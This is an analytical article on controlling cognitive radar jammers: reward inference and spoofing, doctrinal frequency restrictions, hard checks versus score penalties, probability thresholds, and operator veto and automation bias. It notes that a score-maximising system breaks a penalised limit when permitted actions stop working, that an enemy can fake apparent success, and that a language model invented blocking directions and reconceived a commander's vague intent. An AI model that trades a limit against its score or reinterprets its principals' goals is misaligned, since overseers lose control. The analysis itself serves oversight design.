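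Some signs that jamming is working are more reliable than others. *Jamming Strategy Optimization through Dual Q-Learning Model against Adaptive Radar* describes a ground radar that, when jamming spoils the echo, either goes back to searching or takes measures against the jamming. A return to searching is a fairly good sign that the jamming worked, but a countermeasure shows only that the radar detected the interference, which it may have overcome.

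Other researchers score something further removed from the commander's goal. *GA-Dueling DQN Jamming Decision-Making Method for Intra-Pulse Frequency Agile Radar* bases the simulated jammer's reward on the jamming-to-signal ratio, the strength of the jamming compared with the radar's own signal. A simulation can calculate that ratio exactly, but in combat the jammer would have to estimate it. A radar that filters out the jamming could also keep tracking its target when the ratio is high.

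Haigh is fairly confident in these inferences. She told the podcast that nobody measures the quality of an enemy's track directly, and that success is certain only when the missile falls into the sea. But engineers have used established algorithms to infer the track's quality for decades, and she thinks they can extend those methods to cognitive systems.

Inference is harder when the enemy knows that the jammer is monitoring its responses. Suppose the weights in the example are equal, and A's crew wants to draw the jamming away from B. Whenever A receives the jammer's full power, the crew switches it back to searching, as though it had lost the aircraft. When the power is split, the crew almost always keeps A operating as if it were tracking, even if it has lost the aircraft. After enough attempts, the system might estimate that full power disrupts A every time and split power only one time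 in five.

Putting all power on A would then score 0.55, compared with 0.5 for putting it all on B and 0.4 for splitting it. The system would move all its power to A, and B would work undisturbed nine times in ten. The operator's weights would not have changed, and the effect assessment would show steady success.

Researchers have already designed simpler tricks against radio jammers. Pourranjbar, Kaddoum and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Deceiving Reactive Jammers in Wireless Networks*, proposed luring a jammer onto a sacrificial channel while real traffic used safe ones. In their analysis, a network with one user and three channels kept more than half the received power it could have had with no jammer. *Timely NextG Communications with Decoy Assistance against Deep Learning-based Jamming* (2024) uses decoy messages against a jammer whose software cannot perfectly tell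 them from real ones. Both methods mislead the jammer about what to attack, while A's crew misleads it about whether its attack worked.

Haigh says that systems can detect a good deal of spoofing by checking which sensor a piece of information came from and how credible it is. But she says engineers can never be sure that nobody is manipulating an algorithm, because the enemy can always find another way.

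### A radar that learns what the jammer wants

A's crew would need to know what the jammer counts as success. Pattanayak, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive ECCM for Mitigating Smart Jammers*, studied how a radar could find this out. The team came from Cornell University and Lockheed Martin, the company that developed BLADE's software, and the abbreviation in the title refers to defences against jamming. They simulated a radar tracking a single target while a jammer interfered. Each side chose a signal with four components, and the jammer chose the one that maximised its own score:

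jammer's score = λ(α₁β₁ + α₂β₂ + α₃β₃ + α₄β₄) − (θ₁β₁² + θ₂β₂² + θ₃β₃² + θ₄β₄²)

The α values are the radar's signal and the β values are the jammer's. The first bracket rewards the jammer for transmitting where the radar does, and λ, set at 0.5, is the weight on that reward. The second bracket penalises the jammer's own transmissions. Like the weights in the two-radar example, its four coefficients, the θ values, express what the jammer's designers care about. The radar had the form of the score and the value of λ, but not the coefficients.

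In each round, the radar chose the signal that would serve it best if its current estimate of the coefficients were right, then observed the jammer's response. A jammer that maximises a score never picks a response that scores worse than another it could have made, so each response ruled out some coefficients. For example, a set of coefficients had to be wrong if it gave the jammer's response in round 10 a lower score against that round's signal than its response in round 4 would have earned. From the coefficients that remained, the radar chose the set furthest from failing any of these tests and used it in the next round. Engineers call this inverse reinforcement learning, because it works backwards from behaviour to the goal.

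The radar began by guessing 0.5 for all four coefficients, while the true values were random numbers between 0 and 1. Over 50 rounds, its estimate moved closer to the true values. The jammer's score fell over the same rounds, partly because the radar's own objective included keeping that score low.

The setup favoured the radar. The jammer was naive, in that it maximised its score without allowing for the possibility that the radar was learning from it. Its coefficients never changed, and the radar observed its responses without noise. The team left noisy observations, and whether the estimate always converges, for later work. The study also leaves out faked success, though an enemy who knew the jammer's score would know what to fake. Even with those limits, the result is a problem for the human operator, who may never see the weights that an enemy radar is estimating.

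Later studies address parts of this problem, often from the side of a jammer or target trying to learn a radar's goals. *Deep multi-intentional inverse reinforcement learning for cognitive multi-function radar inverse cognition* (2024) starts from the fact that radars switch between purposes during a mission, so no single score explains their behaviour. It estimates several scores at once and sorts the observed behaviour among them. A radar watching a jammer would face the same difficulty if operators changed the jammer's priorities in flight, so human intervention could make a jammer harder to read. In *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a simulated target learns what score a radar is trying to maximise while the radar is chasing it.

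*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) explains that many different scores produce identical behaviour, because any score that ranks the options in the same order leads to the same choices. An observer therefore cannot identify the exact score, but an enemy who wants to predict the jammer needs only the ranking. The same work examines how a radar could hide its goals from such an observer. A jammer could presumably do so by sometimes choosing lower-scoring options, but its operators would then also find its behaviour harder to relate to the goal they had set.

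Two papers from 2026 drop more of the simplifying assumptions. In *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization* (2026), a radar learns how to respond to a jammer without prior knowledge of it. *From Simulation to Semi-Physical Validation*, published in July, notes that many earlier studies treat the jammer as a fixed part of the surroundings. It tests a radar against an intelligent jammer, and the testing goes beyond pure simulation. All of this is still research, and none of it shows that a radar in service can infer a jammer's goals. The survey *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (2025) repeats the criticism that most studies assume jammers far simpler than real ones, often with only a single round of interaction.

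### Goals in ordinary language

A person who could state the goal in words would not need to choose weights. *Small Language Model Enabled Autonomous Agent for Language-Conditioned Cognitive Radar* (Ahmad, Zaman and colleagues, August 2026) tests a system that takes instructions in words. The system controls a radar that resists jamming but does not jam anything itself, so its errors degrade the radar's own picture without affecting other people's equipment.

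The user types a command, such as an order to track a target at 10 degrees while a strong jammer transmits from another direction. A language model small enough to run on one workstation picks a method from a fixed list and sets the method's parameters, and separate software does the calculations. The team wrote ten versions of a command for each of six kinds of task and ran each version three times, for a total of 180 trials on synthetic data.

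The system succeeded from start to finish in 155 of 180 trials (86.1%), compared with 15.0% for a controller that matched keywords to fixed rules. Removing either the language model's radar-specific instructions or the calculating software cut the system's success rate to about half.

In 16 of the 25 failures, the model picked the wrong method. Eight times it repeated its instruction that one method needs plenty of data, then used that method on very little. Three times it took a phrase like "junk everywhere off-axis" as an order to block particular directions and made up a list of them, when the user wanted the radar to be less sensitive everywhere outside its main beam.

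In the other nine failures, the method was right but the result was wrong. In three of these, the user asked for a level of −30 decibels and the model passed on +30, an obvious mistake because the calculation broke down. But in the two-radar example, reversing the sign of A's weight would reward the system for leaving A alone, and the software would still produce scores that looked normal.

The sixth kind of task is the most like giving a subordinate a vague order. The user says only that there is strong interference and asks for a robust strategy. The model passed if it asked for the missing information or stated reasonable assumptions and carried on. It passed every time, since all 25 failures were in other categories, but Ahmad and colleagues do not report how often it asked. A commander might accept a stated assumption when a radar is only listening more carefully, but want to be asked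 before a jammer transmits.

Each run took between 9 and 13.5 seconds, nearly all of it in the language model. That is far too slow for choosing individual signals, but quick enough for setting or changing a goal. Language would therefore probably come in above the fast loop, converted into a score that the loop can maximise.

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that would let commanders direct autonomous vehicles through "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". The formula also uses effects, constraints and priorities, so the software would still have to convert the words into numbers or choices.

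*Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) covers a related case, in which a language model itself assigns interceptors to incoming targets. A conventional algorithm makes the first assignment, and the model then revises it at each step from a written description of the scene. Other software checks the format of each answer before the interceptors act on it. This check can catch an answer that makes no sense, but not a plausible answer that serves the wrong goal.

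Davidovic, a philosopher who studies military AI, thinks language models differ from earlier systems most in how they interpret goals. With earlier systems, engineers had to anticipate each goal and code it before deployment. A commander can tell an agent built on a language model during an operation that a hostage may be in one of several trucks, and the agent can work out what to look for. It does so by breaking the goal into smaller goals of its own and reordering them as the situation changes. Its memory of earlier events also affects how it interprets the next order, so two situations that look the same to the commander can produce different responses. In Davidovic's view, the model ends up reconceiving the commander's intent.

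She is writing about agents that help select targets for attack, and she argues from how such agents work, without an experiment. Ahmad and colleagues measured a small case of the same thing in their tests, where the model turned a user's vague but sensible words into a precise instruction by making up blocking directions.

An agent that can ask questions recovers part of what an objective function loses, but Davidovic objects that the model also decides when to ask. Officers decide that too, but their commander has usually trained with them and can hold them responsible for a bad guess. Whether steering by goals still amounts to control under those conditions is a separate question. Planners could reduce the risk of misreading by using language only before the mission. They could type in the goal, have the model propose weights for A and B, and see on a simulator which radar the jammer would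 abandon. That would show the difference between 0.60 and 0.65 before takeoff, though only for radars the planners had included.

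## Constraints: what can be forbidden in advance

Constraints are limits that people set before the mission on how a cognitive system can pursue its goal. They are needed because the objective function, the score that the system maximises, sets the goal without ruling out any way of reaching it. Paul Tilghman of DARPA thought electronic warfare could be fully autonomous within limits, but he did not list them. US military doctrine lists some. The doctrine was written for jammers that people operate, but planners could apply most of it to a system that picks its own countermeasures.

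### What planners can limit

The Joint Chiefs of Staff published this doctrine in May 2020 to replace an older manual on electronic warfare. It provides for rules on location, time, frequency, power and waveform. Planners can also restrict which types of emitter the system may jam, and set the minimum confidence an identification must reach before the system jams. The examples in the table are invented.

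| Limit | Example | What the system must get right to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | No transmission in a listed band | Its own frequency |
| Time | No jamming before 02:10 | The time |
| Power | No more than a set number of watts | Its own output |
| Place | No jamming within 50 km of an airport | Its position, and where its signal goes |
| Technique | Only certain kinds of waveform | The waveform it is producing |
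| Type of target | Hostile radars only | What another transmitter is, and who uses it |
| Confidence | Only if 95% sure the radar is hostile | How often its own identifications are right |

A system can comply with a limit on frequency, time or power by checking only its own settings. An enemy can't change the frequency that the jammer is set to, and engineers can test the limit on a bench before the mission. But transmitters emit weak signals on frequencies that nobody selected. One set to 500 megahertz, for example, also emits a faint signal at 1,000 megahertz. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list such stray emissions among the causes of accidental interference, and make users responsible for maintaining equipment so that it stays within its authorised settings. A system that maximises a score may add to the problem, because it will transmit right up to the edge of a forbidden band if jamming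 works best there. Planners therefore need to leave a margin.

Limits on place are less secure, because radio energy can cross the boundary of a protected zone. An aircraft that keeps its jammer silent within 50 km of an airport could still disrupt the airport's radar from 60 km away. Weather can also carry a signal further than planners expected. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a temperature inversion, in which warm air lies above cooler air, can do this to signals above 30 megahertz. The aircraft also has to know its position, often from satellite navigation, which enemies try to jam. Planners can enlarge the zone to allow for these problems, but the aircraft then has to leave more enemy radars alone.

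Limits on technique can defeat the purpose of a cognitive system. If engineers permit only waveforms they have already tested, they know what the system can transmit, but it becomes a threat library with a better selection method. They could instead let the system create waveforms within bounds, such as a maximum bandwidth, power and duration. The waveform it used would be untested, but planners would know how much of the spectrum it could affect and for how long.

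### The restricted frequency list

Commanders protect important signals mainly through the joint restricted frequency list, which specifies which frequencies are restricted, when and where. Taboo frequencies are friendly ones so important that forces must never deliberately jam them, including international distress and safety channels. Protected frequencies are friendly ones used in a particular operation, and planners list them for a set period to prevent accidental jamming. Guarded frequencies are enemy ones that intelligence staff are listening to, so a commander weighs the benefit of jamming them against the intelligence that would be lost.

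Software can enforce the taboo and protected entries by comparing frequencies. The guarded entries identify in advance the enemy radios that are worth more as sources of intelligence than as targets, which the system cannot judge from their signals. However, a list of frequencies has the same weakness as the threat library. If an enemy radio moves to a new frequency, its entry no longer covers it, and the jammer can attack a source that the commander wanted to keep. Intelligence staff can request protection at short notice, but that helps only if the new entry reaches the aircraft in time.

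The word "deliberately" in the definition of taboo frequencies also needs interpreting. With a human crew, it separates choosing to jam a distress channel from jamming it by accident. But a system that learns by trying countermeasures might select that channel only to test how an enemy radar reacts, without anyone intending to disrupt distress calls. The safest reading is that the ban covers every transmission the system selects, including its experiments, and engineers have to design the system to follow it.

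A longer list of restricted frequencies is not always safer. The doctrine limits the list to the minimum number that friendly forces need, and each entry reduces the jammer's options. An enemy can also hide in the frequencies left unjammed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that enemies already use commercial equipment to hide among civilians, which makes them harder to target. If a jammer never transmitted in certain bands, an observant enemy would eventually learn which bands are safe.

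Staff keep revising the list during an operation, but an aircraft that loses its data link still has the list it took off with. Engineers therefore have to decide what happens when the list goes out of date. If permissions to jam expire, the aircraft stops jamming after a set time without contact. If only the restrictions expire, as protected entries are meant to, the system is allowed to jam more the longer it is cut off.

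### Who may order jamming, and who may lift a restriction

The doctrine divides authority over jamming. The electromagnetic spectrum coordinating authority issues the restricted frequency list. The operations directorate of the joint commander's staff normally holds this role and often delegates it to the head of the staff's spectrum cell. The coordinating authority does not track or direct individual transmissions. The electromagnetic attack control authority can order forces to transmit or to stop.

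The joint commander should pass control authority down to the lowest level that has a picture of the signals in the area, positive control of the jammer, and the ability to monitor and assess its transmissions to correct them. A Growler's electronic warfare officer may have all three. A fighter pilot who learns about a countermeasure only after the system has used it can switch the jammer off, but can hardly assess what it transmits. The system may have the best picture of the signals, but software cannot hold control authority because the doctrine defines it as a commander's authority.

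A US commander may not have the authority to permit transmissions in a friendly country, because each country has a sovereign right to approve transmissions on its territory. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that commanders and operators can face criminal or financial liability for breaking the host country's rules. An operator could therefore be liable for transmitting on a frequency that software chose.

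Only the coordinating authority can lift a restriction on the list, after it or its delegate decides that jamming is worth more than the friendly use or the intelligence at stake. The provision makes no exception for taboo frequencies, so the authority can lift even a ban that is meant to hold at all times. The staff officer who makes that decision knows the operation and can be held responsible for the result.

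The largest exception needs no approval, since "the self-protection of friendly forces has priority over all controls". A crew with a missile on the way may jam on any frequency. This makes sense for people, but in a cognitive system it could weaken the whole list, depending on who invokes the exception. A person still decides if the pilot has a switch that suspends the list. But if the system suspends the list whenever it detects a radar guiding a missile, even the frequency limits hold only as long as the system identifies threats correctly. A false alarm near an airport would then allow it to jam the taboo frequencies too.

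The scope of the exception is also open to argument. It could cover only an aircraft protecting itself, or also a Growler protecting the strike group it escorts, which is much of what a Growler does. Planners would have to choose a reading before engineers could program the exception, and no public account of BLADE or ARC describes how either system would have handled it.

### Blocking a transmission or penalising it

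Engineers can build a limit into a system in several ways, and the choice affects how firmly the limit holds. One way is to put a separate check between the decision software and the transmitter. The check compares each requested transmission with a list of limits and blocks any that violate them. It does not optimize for anything, so it cannot relax a limit to get a better result. Nothing the system learns in flight changes the check, and testers can try it against every limit on the list.

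Another way is to subtract a penalty from the score whenever the system breaks the limit. In the earlier example of a jammer facing radars A and B, splitting the power scored 0.6 when both radars had equal weight. Suppose the jammer could disrupt each radar with probability 0.9 by transmitting in a protected band, for a score of 0.9. A penalty of 0.2 lowers that score to 0.7, which is still above 0.6, so the system breaks the limit. A penalty of 0.4 lowers it to 0.5, so the system splits the power and stays out of the band.

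Even the larger penalty may not keep the system out of the protected band for the whole mission. Suppose the radars adapt to the jamming, and the system learns that its best permitted action now scores only 0.4. Transmitting in the protected band still scores 0.5, so the system enters it even though the penalty has not changed. The penalty therefore fails when permitted jamming stops working, which is when the system has most to gain from entering the band.

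A large enough penalty would prevent this when a transmission is certain to break the limit. No action in the example can score more than 1, so a penalty of 2 is enough. But it is often uncertain whether an action would break a limit, and then the system subtracts only the expected penalty. Suppose the limit forbids disrupting civil radars, and the system estimates a 10% chance that the action scoring 0.9 would disrupt one. With a penalty of 2, the expected penalty is 0.2, which leaves a score of 0.7, and the system goes ahead.

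Raising the penalty to 10 makes the expected penalty 1.0, so the system does not take the action. But the action gains only 0.3 over splitting the power, so the system would rule it out whenever the chance of hitting a civil radar exceeded 3%. It would leave alone many radars that it could not identify with confidence, including the unfamiliar ones it was built to jam.

A middle option is to remove forbidden actions from the set that the system searches, as C does in the formula for expected score. This prevents the system from trading a violation for a higher score as firmly as a separate check does, but the decision software applies the limit, so one fault could corrupt both the choice and the limit. Engineers could use both methods. DARPA and its contractors have not published which, if any, they used in BLADE or ARC.

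A check that is separate from the decision software has to report to it which transmissions were blocked. Otherwise, the software will record that it sent a countermeasure and the radar kept tracking, and it will learn that the countermeasure does not work even though it was never transmitted. The check can enforce only rules about things it can measure. It can compare a frequency with a list, but to enforce a rule such as "hostile radars only" it would need an identification, probably from the same software it is supposed to limit.

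### Hostile radars only

A rule that forbids certain types of target is only as reliable as the system's ability to identify them. John Thompson of Northrop Grumman told Aviation Today that hostile emitters are sometimes disguised as neutral ones, with nearly identical signals. If the disguise works, a rule that protects neutral emitters also protects the enemy radar, so enemies have a reason to try it.

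Some cases would remain difficult even if the system identified every radar perfectly. Thompson gives the example of an air traffic control radar that serves both hostile military aircraft and airliners. It is hostile because controllers use it to direct enemy fighters, and civil because airliners depend on it. A rule that permits jamming hostile radars would allow an attack on it, but a rule against jamming civil radars would forbid one. The system cannot tell from the signal which rule should take priority.

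Planners can settle this in advance for radars they know about. Under the doctrine, they should identify airports and other civil sites that are vulnerable to interference, and networks that protect human life are an example of targets that may be off limits. Planners could list the airport radar's frequencies and location and forbid jamming them. A separate check can then enforce the limit on frequency and place without judging who uses the radar. This would not protect a mobile radar that arrived after planning, or an airport radar that switched to an unlisted frequency.

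The military drawback of this protection is that the enemy can keep using the radar to direct fighters. The restriction may also remain after it is no longer needed. If airlines stop flying because of the fighting, an officer who knows this can ask the coordinating authority to lift the restriction, but the system would keep applying it until somebody changed the list. Planners could make the restriction conditional, for example by allowing jamming once no airliner has appeared for an hour, but it would then depend again on the system's judgement, in this case about which aircraft are airliners.

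Satellite navigation raises the same problem on a larger scale, because soldiers and civilians use the same systems. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want planners to analyse the effects on civilian users thoroughly while they are still comparing plans. That analysis requires time and regional knowledge that an aircraft's software is unlikely to have.

### Approval above a set probability

Under Thompson's idea of pre-arrangement, people would approve jamming in advance even when the system has to make the identification itself, on condition that it reached "a certain probability of positive ID". He did not name a figure, but a commander might, for example, approve jamming any radar that the system is at least 95% sure is hostile. Thompson said that automatic target recognition, in which software identifies targets for weapons, already worked this way.

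The idea is attractive because the system can act at once and the commander has set a standard that sounds easy to understand. But the probability is the system's own estimate, and it depends on how many of the emitters in the area are hostile.

Suppose a classifier, the software that sorts emitters into types, recognises 95% of hostile emitters and flags 2% of other emitters as hostile. The table shows its results for 2,000 emitters in two regions.

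| | Half are hostile | 5% are hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile emitters | 1,000 | 100 |
| Hostile emitters flagged | 950 | 95 |
| Other emitters | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| Other emitters flagged | 20 | 38 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 950 ÷ 970 = 97.9% | 95 ÷ 133 = 71.4% |

The classifier is equally good in both regions, but the second has so many harmless emitters that even a 2% error rate produces a lot of false alarms. A 95% rule should permit jamming only in the first.

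Suppose the system was set up for the first region, where half of emitters are hostile, and the aircraft flies home along a coast full of ships and airports, where 5% are. If the software still uses the 50% figure, it will report a 97.9% probability that each flagged emitter is hostile, which passes the 95% rule, and jam it. More than one in four of those emitters will not be hostile, although the commander meant to accept at most one mistake in 20. With this classifier, a flag meets the 95% standard only where at least two in seven emitters are hostile.

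The mistake is worse for borderline signals. A real classifier would probably give each signal a probability instead of a yes or no. If that probability is based on half of emitters being hostile, a rating of 95% means that a hostile emitter is 19 times as likely as any other to produce that signal. Along the coast, other emitters outnumber hostile ones by 19 to 1, so the two ratios cancel and the true chance is 50%. For a true chance of 95% there, the commander would have to require a displayed probability of about 99.7%.

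An engineer could easily build in the assumption that half are hostile without meaning to, by training the classifier on equal numbers of hostile and other signals. Engineers may also have little choice of training data. According to Aviation Today, the little signal data they have is typically unlabelled and out of date, so it is unlikely to match the mix of emitters on a particular route.

This error can be corrected. Staff already compile a picture of friendly, enemy and neutral emitters for each operation, and planners could use it to estimate the hostile share in each area. The system could also check the figure in flight. If half the emitters were hostile, it would flag nearly half of those it detected, but along the coast it would flag about one in 15. If it flagged only one or two of the first 20 emitters instead of about ten, that would be strong evidence that the setting was wrong.

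The error rates themselves are harder to correct, because engineers measure them on the radars they have. Suppose the coast has unfamiliar civil radars, and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless emitters instead of 2%. It would flag 95 hostile emitters and 95 others, so only half its flags would be right. A system that estimated the hostile share from its own flags would count the extra false alarms as extra hostile radars, and report that about 81% of flags were right. That estimate would fail a 95% rule but pass an 80% one.

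### Choosing the number

Any threshold implies a view of how bad each kind of mistake is. Let B be the benefit of jamming a hostile radar and H the harm of jamming a harmless one. If p is the probability that the radar is hostile, jamming is worthwhile on average when pB > (1 − p)H, or equivalently when p > H ÷ (B + H). A threshold of 95% therefore makes sense only if jamming a harmless radar is 19 times as bad as leaving a hostile one alone.

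Few commanders would accept that ratio for a radar that might be guiding a missile at their aircraft. If leaving it alone were nine times as bad as jamming a harmless radar, the threshold would be 10%. Near a busy airport in poor weather, the same commander might want to be almost certain before jamming. Planners would therefore need different thresholds for different areas and threats.

Tilghman's view that jamming mistakes do little harm supports low thresholds. He told AFCEA that a system can correct them almost immediately, while the risks of the alternative are very high. This is convincing for a few seconds of interference with a fishing boat's radar, but much less so when an air traffic controller loses sight of airliners on approach, because a few seconds may matter there. Tilghman also assumes that the system, or somebody watching it, notices the mistake. Effect assessment might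 not reveal it, because a harmless radar that stops working properly can look like a successful attack on a hostile one.

A threshold also applies to each emitter separately, so it doesn't limit the total harm. If the system jams 100 emitters and each is 95% likely to be hostile, about five will probably be harmless. Aircraft with the same software could also all misidentify the same airport radar and jam it one after another. Planners could guard against this by capping how long any aircraft, or the whole formation, may jam an emitter that is not in the threat library. The cap for a single aircraft would be reliable because its system would only have to time its own transmissions. A cap for the formation would work only while the aircraft could exchange data.

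## Watching and stopping the system during a mission

Planners can forbid only the mistakes they foresee. Control over the rest depends on what the operator can do while the system is jamming. An operator can approve each action, veto an action before a deadline, change the goal or stop the system. The table shows what each option requires and what happens if the operator is too busy to respond.

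| Form of control | What the operator has to judge | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Whether the proposed countermeasure is right | The jammer stays silent |
| Veto before a deadline | The same, against the clock | The jammer transmits when the time runs out |
| Change the goal | Whether the goal still suits the mission | The system pursues the old goal |
| Stop the system | Whether the jamming does more harm than good | The jamming continues |

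### Approval and veto

*The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army Research Laboratory report on air defence (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), reproduces the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the operator approves. At level 6, it allows the operator a limited time to veto the action before it acts. At levels 7 to 9, it acts first and then informs the operator automatically (level 7), on request (level 8) or only if it decides to (level 9). At level 10, it ignores the operator.

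At level 5 the system acts only if the operator approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the operator vetoes. If an officer is busy on the radio when an unfamiliar radar appears, the system therefore does nothing at level 5 and goes ahead at level 6. Planners could require approval near an airport, where doing nothing is the safer default, and allow a veto near a missile battery, where acting is safer.

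A veto works only if the operator can decide before the deadline. If the deadline is 3 seconds and an officer takes 2 seconds to read a proposal and decide, the officer can handle one proposal at a time. If two arrive together, the officer decides on the second after 4 seconds, one second after the jammer starts transmitting. With three, the last decision comes three seconds late. An air defence site may use one radar to search and another to guide missiles, so proposals are likely to arrive together just when the aircraft comes under attack.

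In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an essay on launching and defending against hypersonic weapons, Cowen and Williams (2021) distinguish "management by consent", in which the operator has to agree to an action, from "management by exception", in which the operator only reacts. They prefer consent because it keeps the operator engaged, except when almost no time remains. Self-protection jamming against a missile often happens under that time pressure, so their preference may not apply in many of the cases that matter most. DARPA required ARC to work both autonomously and with a human in the loop, but public accounts of the program do not mention an operator veto.

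### Two seconds and 200 decisions

The number of decisions a system makes before its operator can stop it is the operator's reaction time divided by the time per decision. Suppose a hypothetical jammer makes one decision every 10 milliseconds, and its operator needs 2 seconds to notice a problem and press a stop button. The jammer will make 200 decisions before it stops. No public evidence shows that BLADE or ARC made decisions that fast.

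The number of decisions a system makes in a given time is a poor guide to the harm it could do. If it makes 200 decisions in two seconds and all of them adjust the jamming of one radar, a mistake causes two seconds of interference with that radar. If it makes ten decisions about each emitter instead, it could disrupt 20 emitters in the same time, and the operator might know about only the first.

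Requiring approval for every decision would avoid this, but the system would make one decision in the time it now makes 200. Approval is more practical when the system is searching for a countermeasure, because it has to wait after each attempt to see how the radar reacts. If the wait is half a second, a search of 300 attempts takes 150 seconds, and an operator who reacts in 2 seconds can stop it within about four attempts. Approving every attempt would add 2 seconds to each and lengthen the search to 750 seconds. A stop button therefore gives much better control over a slow search than over fast choices, and the same system may do both.

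Engineers could limit the exposure without relying on the operator to be quick. The system could pause automatically after half a second of jamming any emitter that is not in the threat library, and resume only when the operator approves. It would make at most 50 decisions before the pause. But an operator who began reading when the jamming began would approve 1.5 seconds after it paused, and a missile radar would be unjammed for that long.

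All these figures apply only if the operator can see the problem as soon as it starts. If the first sign is a complaint that takes three minutes to reach the aircraft, the system makes 18,000 decisions in the meantime.

### What the operator can see

Nobody in the cockpit can see or hear whether jamming is working. A pilot may see a missile hit or miss, but an officer who jams a radar looks at a display, and most of what it shows comes from the system itself, which identifies the radar, reports its own transmissions and estimates their effect.

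The display can therefore look right even when the system has misidentified a radar. If the system mistakes an airport's radar for a hostile one and jams it, the officer may see a hostile radar, a countermeasure and then a successful result. The officer would see the same thing if an enemy crew pretended the jamming had worked in order to draw it away from another radar.

The officer has some evidence from other sources. An incoming missile warning shows that the jamming has failed, though it comes late. Another aircraft might report that a radar is still tracking it. A separate receiver could record the frequency and power the jammer is transmitting, which would expose a fault in the transmitter. None of these would show that the jamming had blinded a harmless radar, and probably only the people using that radar would know.

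Checking this evidence takes effort, which designers often leave out of their plans. *Detecting Occurrences of the "Substitution Myth"* (2016), a systems engineering paper, uses electronic warfare self-protection as one of its two examples. It argues that a machine cannot simply take a person's place in a task, because somebody then has to make sure that the machine is working properly. The paper offers a template for including that supervision in a system's design. For a cognitive jammer, the template would prompt designers to consider who checks the identification, the transmission and the effect. In a Growler the same officer would probably do all three, and in a single-seat fighter the pilot would do them while flying.

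Showing the operator more of the system's reasoning can make matters worse. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), 24 US Army aviators did four tasks at once on a computer while software monitored their workload and could take over part of the work. The display either showed what the software was doing and why, or hid this. The aviators either chose whether to hand over a task, or the software took it over regardless. Each aviator tried all four combinations.

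The displays that explained the software raised the aviators' workload, the opposite of what the researchers expected. If the type of display made no difference to workload, a gap at least that large would appear by chance in about two of every thousand such experiments. Aviators using these displays also managed the tasks less efficiently, monitored them less well, had a poorer understanding of the situation and were worse at predicting what would happen next.

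Aviators who chose when to hand over a task understood the situation better during the handover, relied on the software more appropriately and spent less time checking the tasks it was doing. Results were best when aviators chose the timing and the display gave no explanations, and worst when the handover was forced and the display gave explanations. Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the software's reasoning by default and showing it on demand or in particular phases of flight.

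The workload finding probably carries over to jamming, since the participants were military aviators doing several things at once. The advice to hide the reasoning carries over less well. The software in the experiment took over work that the aviators had been doing themselves, so they already knew what good performance looked like. An officer cannot design a countermeasure by hand, and the system's reasons for calling a radar hostile may be the only clue that the system is wrong. The experiment measured workload, awareness and trust, but to settle the question for jamming, researchers would have to measure how often operators catch a bad decision with each display.

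Cowen and Williams recommend instead that the display set out each step of a decision and make the operator criticise it, so that the operator does not simply accept the result. They argue for this without offering measurements, but both recommendations could be right at different moments. An officer with a minute to consider an unfamiliar radar could use the reasoning, while one under attack could not.

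They also describe information that would be worth showing even to a busy operator. Their example is an unmanned boat with seaweed around its propeller. The software raises the engine power to keep the boat on schedule, so the operator sees no problem until the engine reaches full power. A jammer could hide a similar problem by using more and more power against a radar that is adapting. If the display showed only the estimated effect, it would look steady while the share of available power in use rose from 40% to 90%. Displaying that share too would warn the officer that the jamming was about to fail.

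Taking over from the software also has drawbacks. Rowan (2023) ran three experiments, each with 40 participants, on a similar multi-task simulation for the US Naval Postgraduate School dissertation *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*. Workload stayed raised for a time after control of a task passed between person and software. An officer who took over for one difficult radar and then returned control could therefore face this added workload twice. With a jammer, taking over would probably also mean going back to the library's stored responses, which are of little use against the unfamiliar radars that make the system difficult to supervise.

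### When the advice is wrong

No public experiment appears to have tested people supervising a jammer that learns. The closest evidence on approving a machine's suggestions comes from simulated ground combat. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes an experiment in which participants had to find the most dangerous enemy unit on a map and choose a friendly unit to engage it. One version of the software listed the possible pairings with facts such as the distance between units. Three others gave recommendations, either ranking all the pairings, offering the best three or giving only the best one. The recommendations were right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other.

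Correct recommendations made participants faster and more accurate, and recommending a single best choice helped accuracy most. When the software was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with the three versions that made recommendations, but not with the version that only supplied facts. Accuracy fell further when the software was right 80% of the time than when it was right less often. Parasuraman and colleagues attribute this to participants being more likely to follow the software without checking when its mistakes were rarer.

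Researchers call this automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a policy brief from Georgetown University, defines it as a tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. A jammer that identified radars correctly 95% of the time would presumably give officers even less practice at spotting its mistakes than the participants got from software that was right 80% of the time.

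In the experiment, participants could work out a good answer from the facts on the screen. An officer can't work out a good waveform that way, but can still judge whether to jam the radar at all. For that decision, the experiment suggests the display should show the radar's position, when it started transmitting and what lies around it, and leave the officer to decide whether it is hostile.

Parasuraman and colleagues similarly think that software can gather and analyse information with very little human involvement, but that a person should make the final decision when lives are at stake, unless the software is perfectly reliable. They give the example of THAAD, an American system for shooting down ballistic missiles, which automates most of the work up to selecting a response but leaves people in control of carrying it out. A jammer in human-in-the-loop mode could work the same way, if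 the operator had time.

The US Army has met these problems in combat with Patriot, its air defence missile system. Patriot entered service in the early 1980s with some decision-making automated so its crew could handle more threats. In the 1991 and 2003 wars against Iraq, crews let Patriot engage ballistic missiles automatically while they monitored it. Hawley and colleagues count those engagements as successes but also report an unacceptable number of attacks on friendly forces, particularly in 2003, because the system misclassified what it was tracking.

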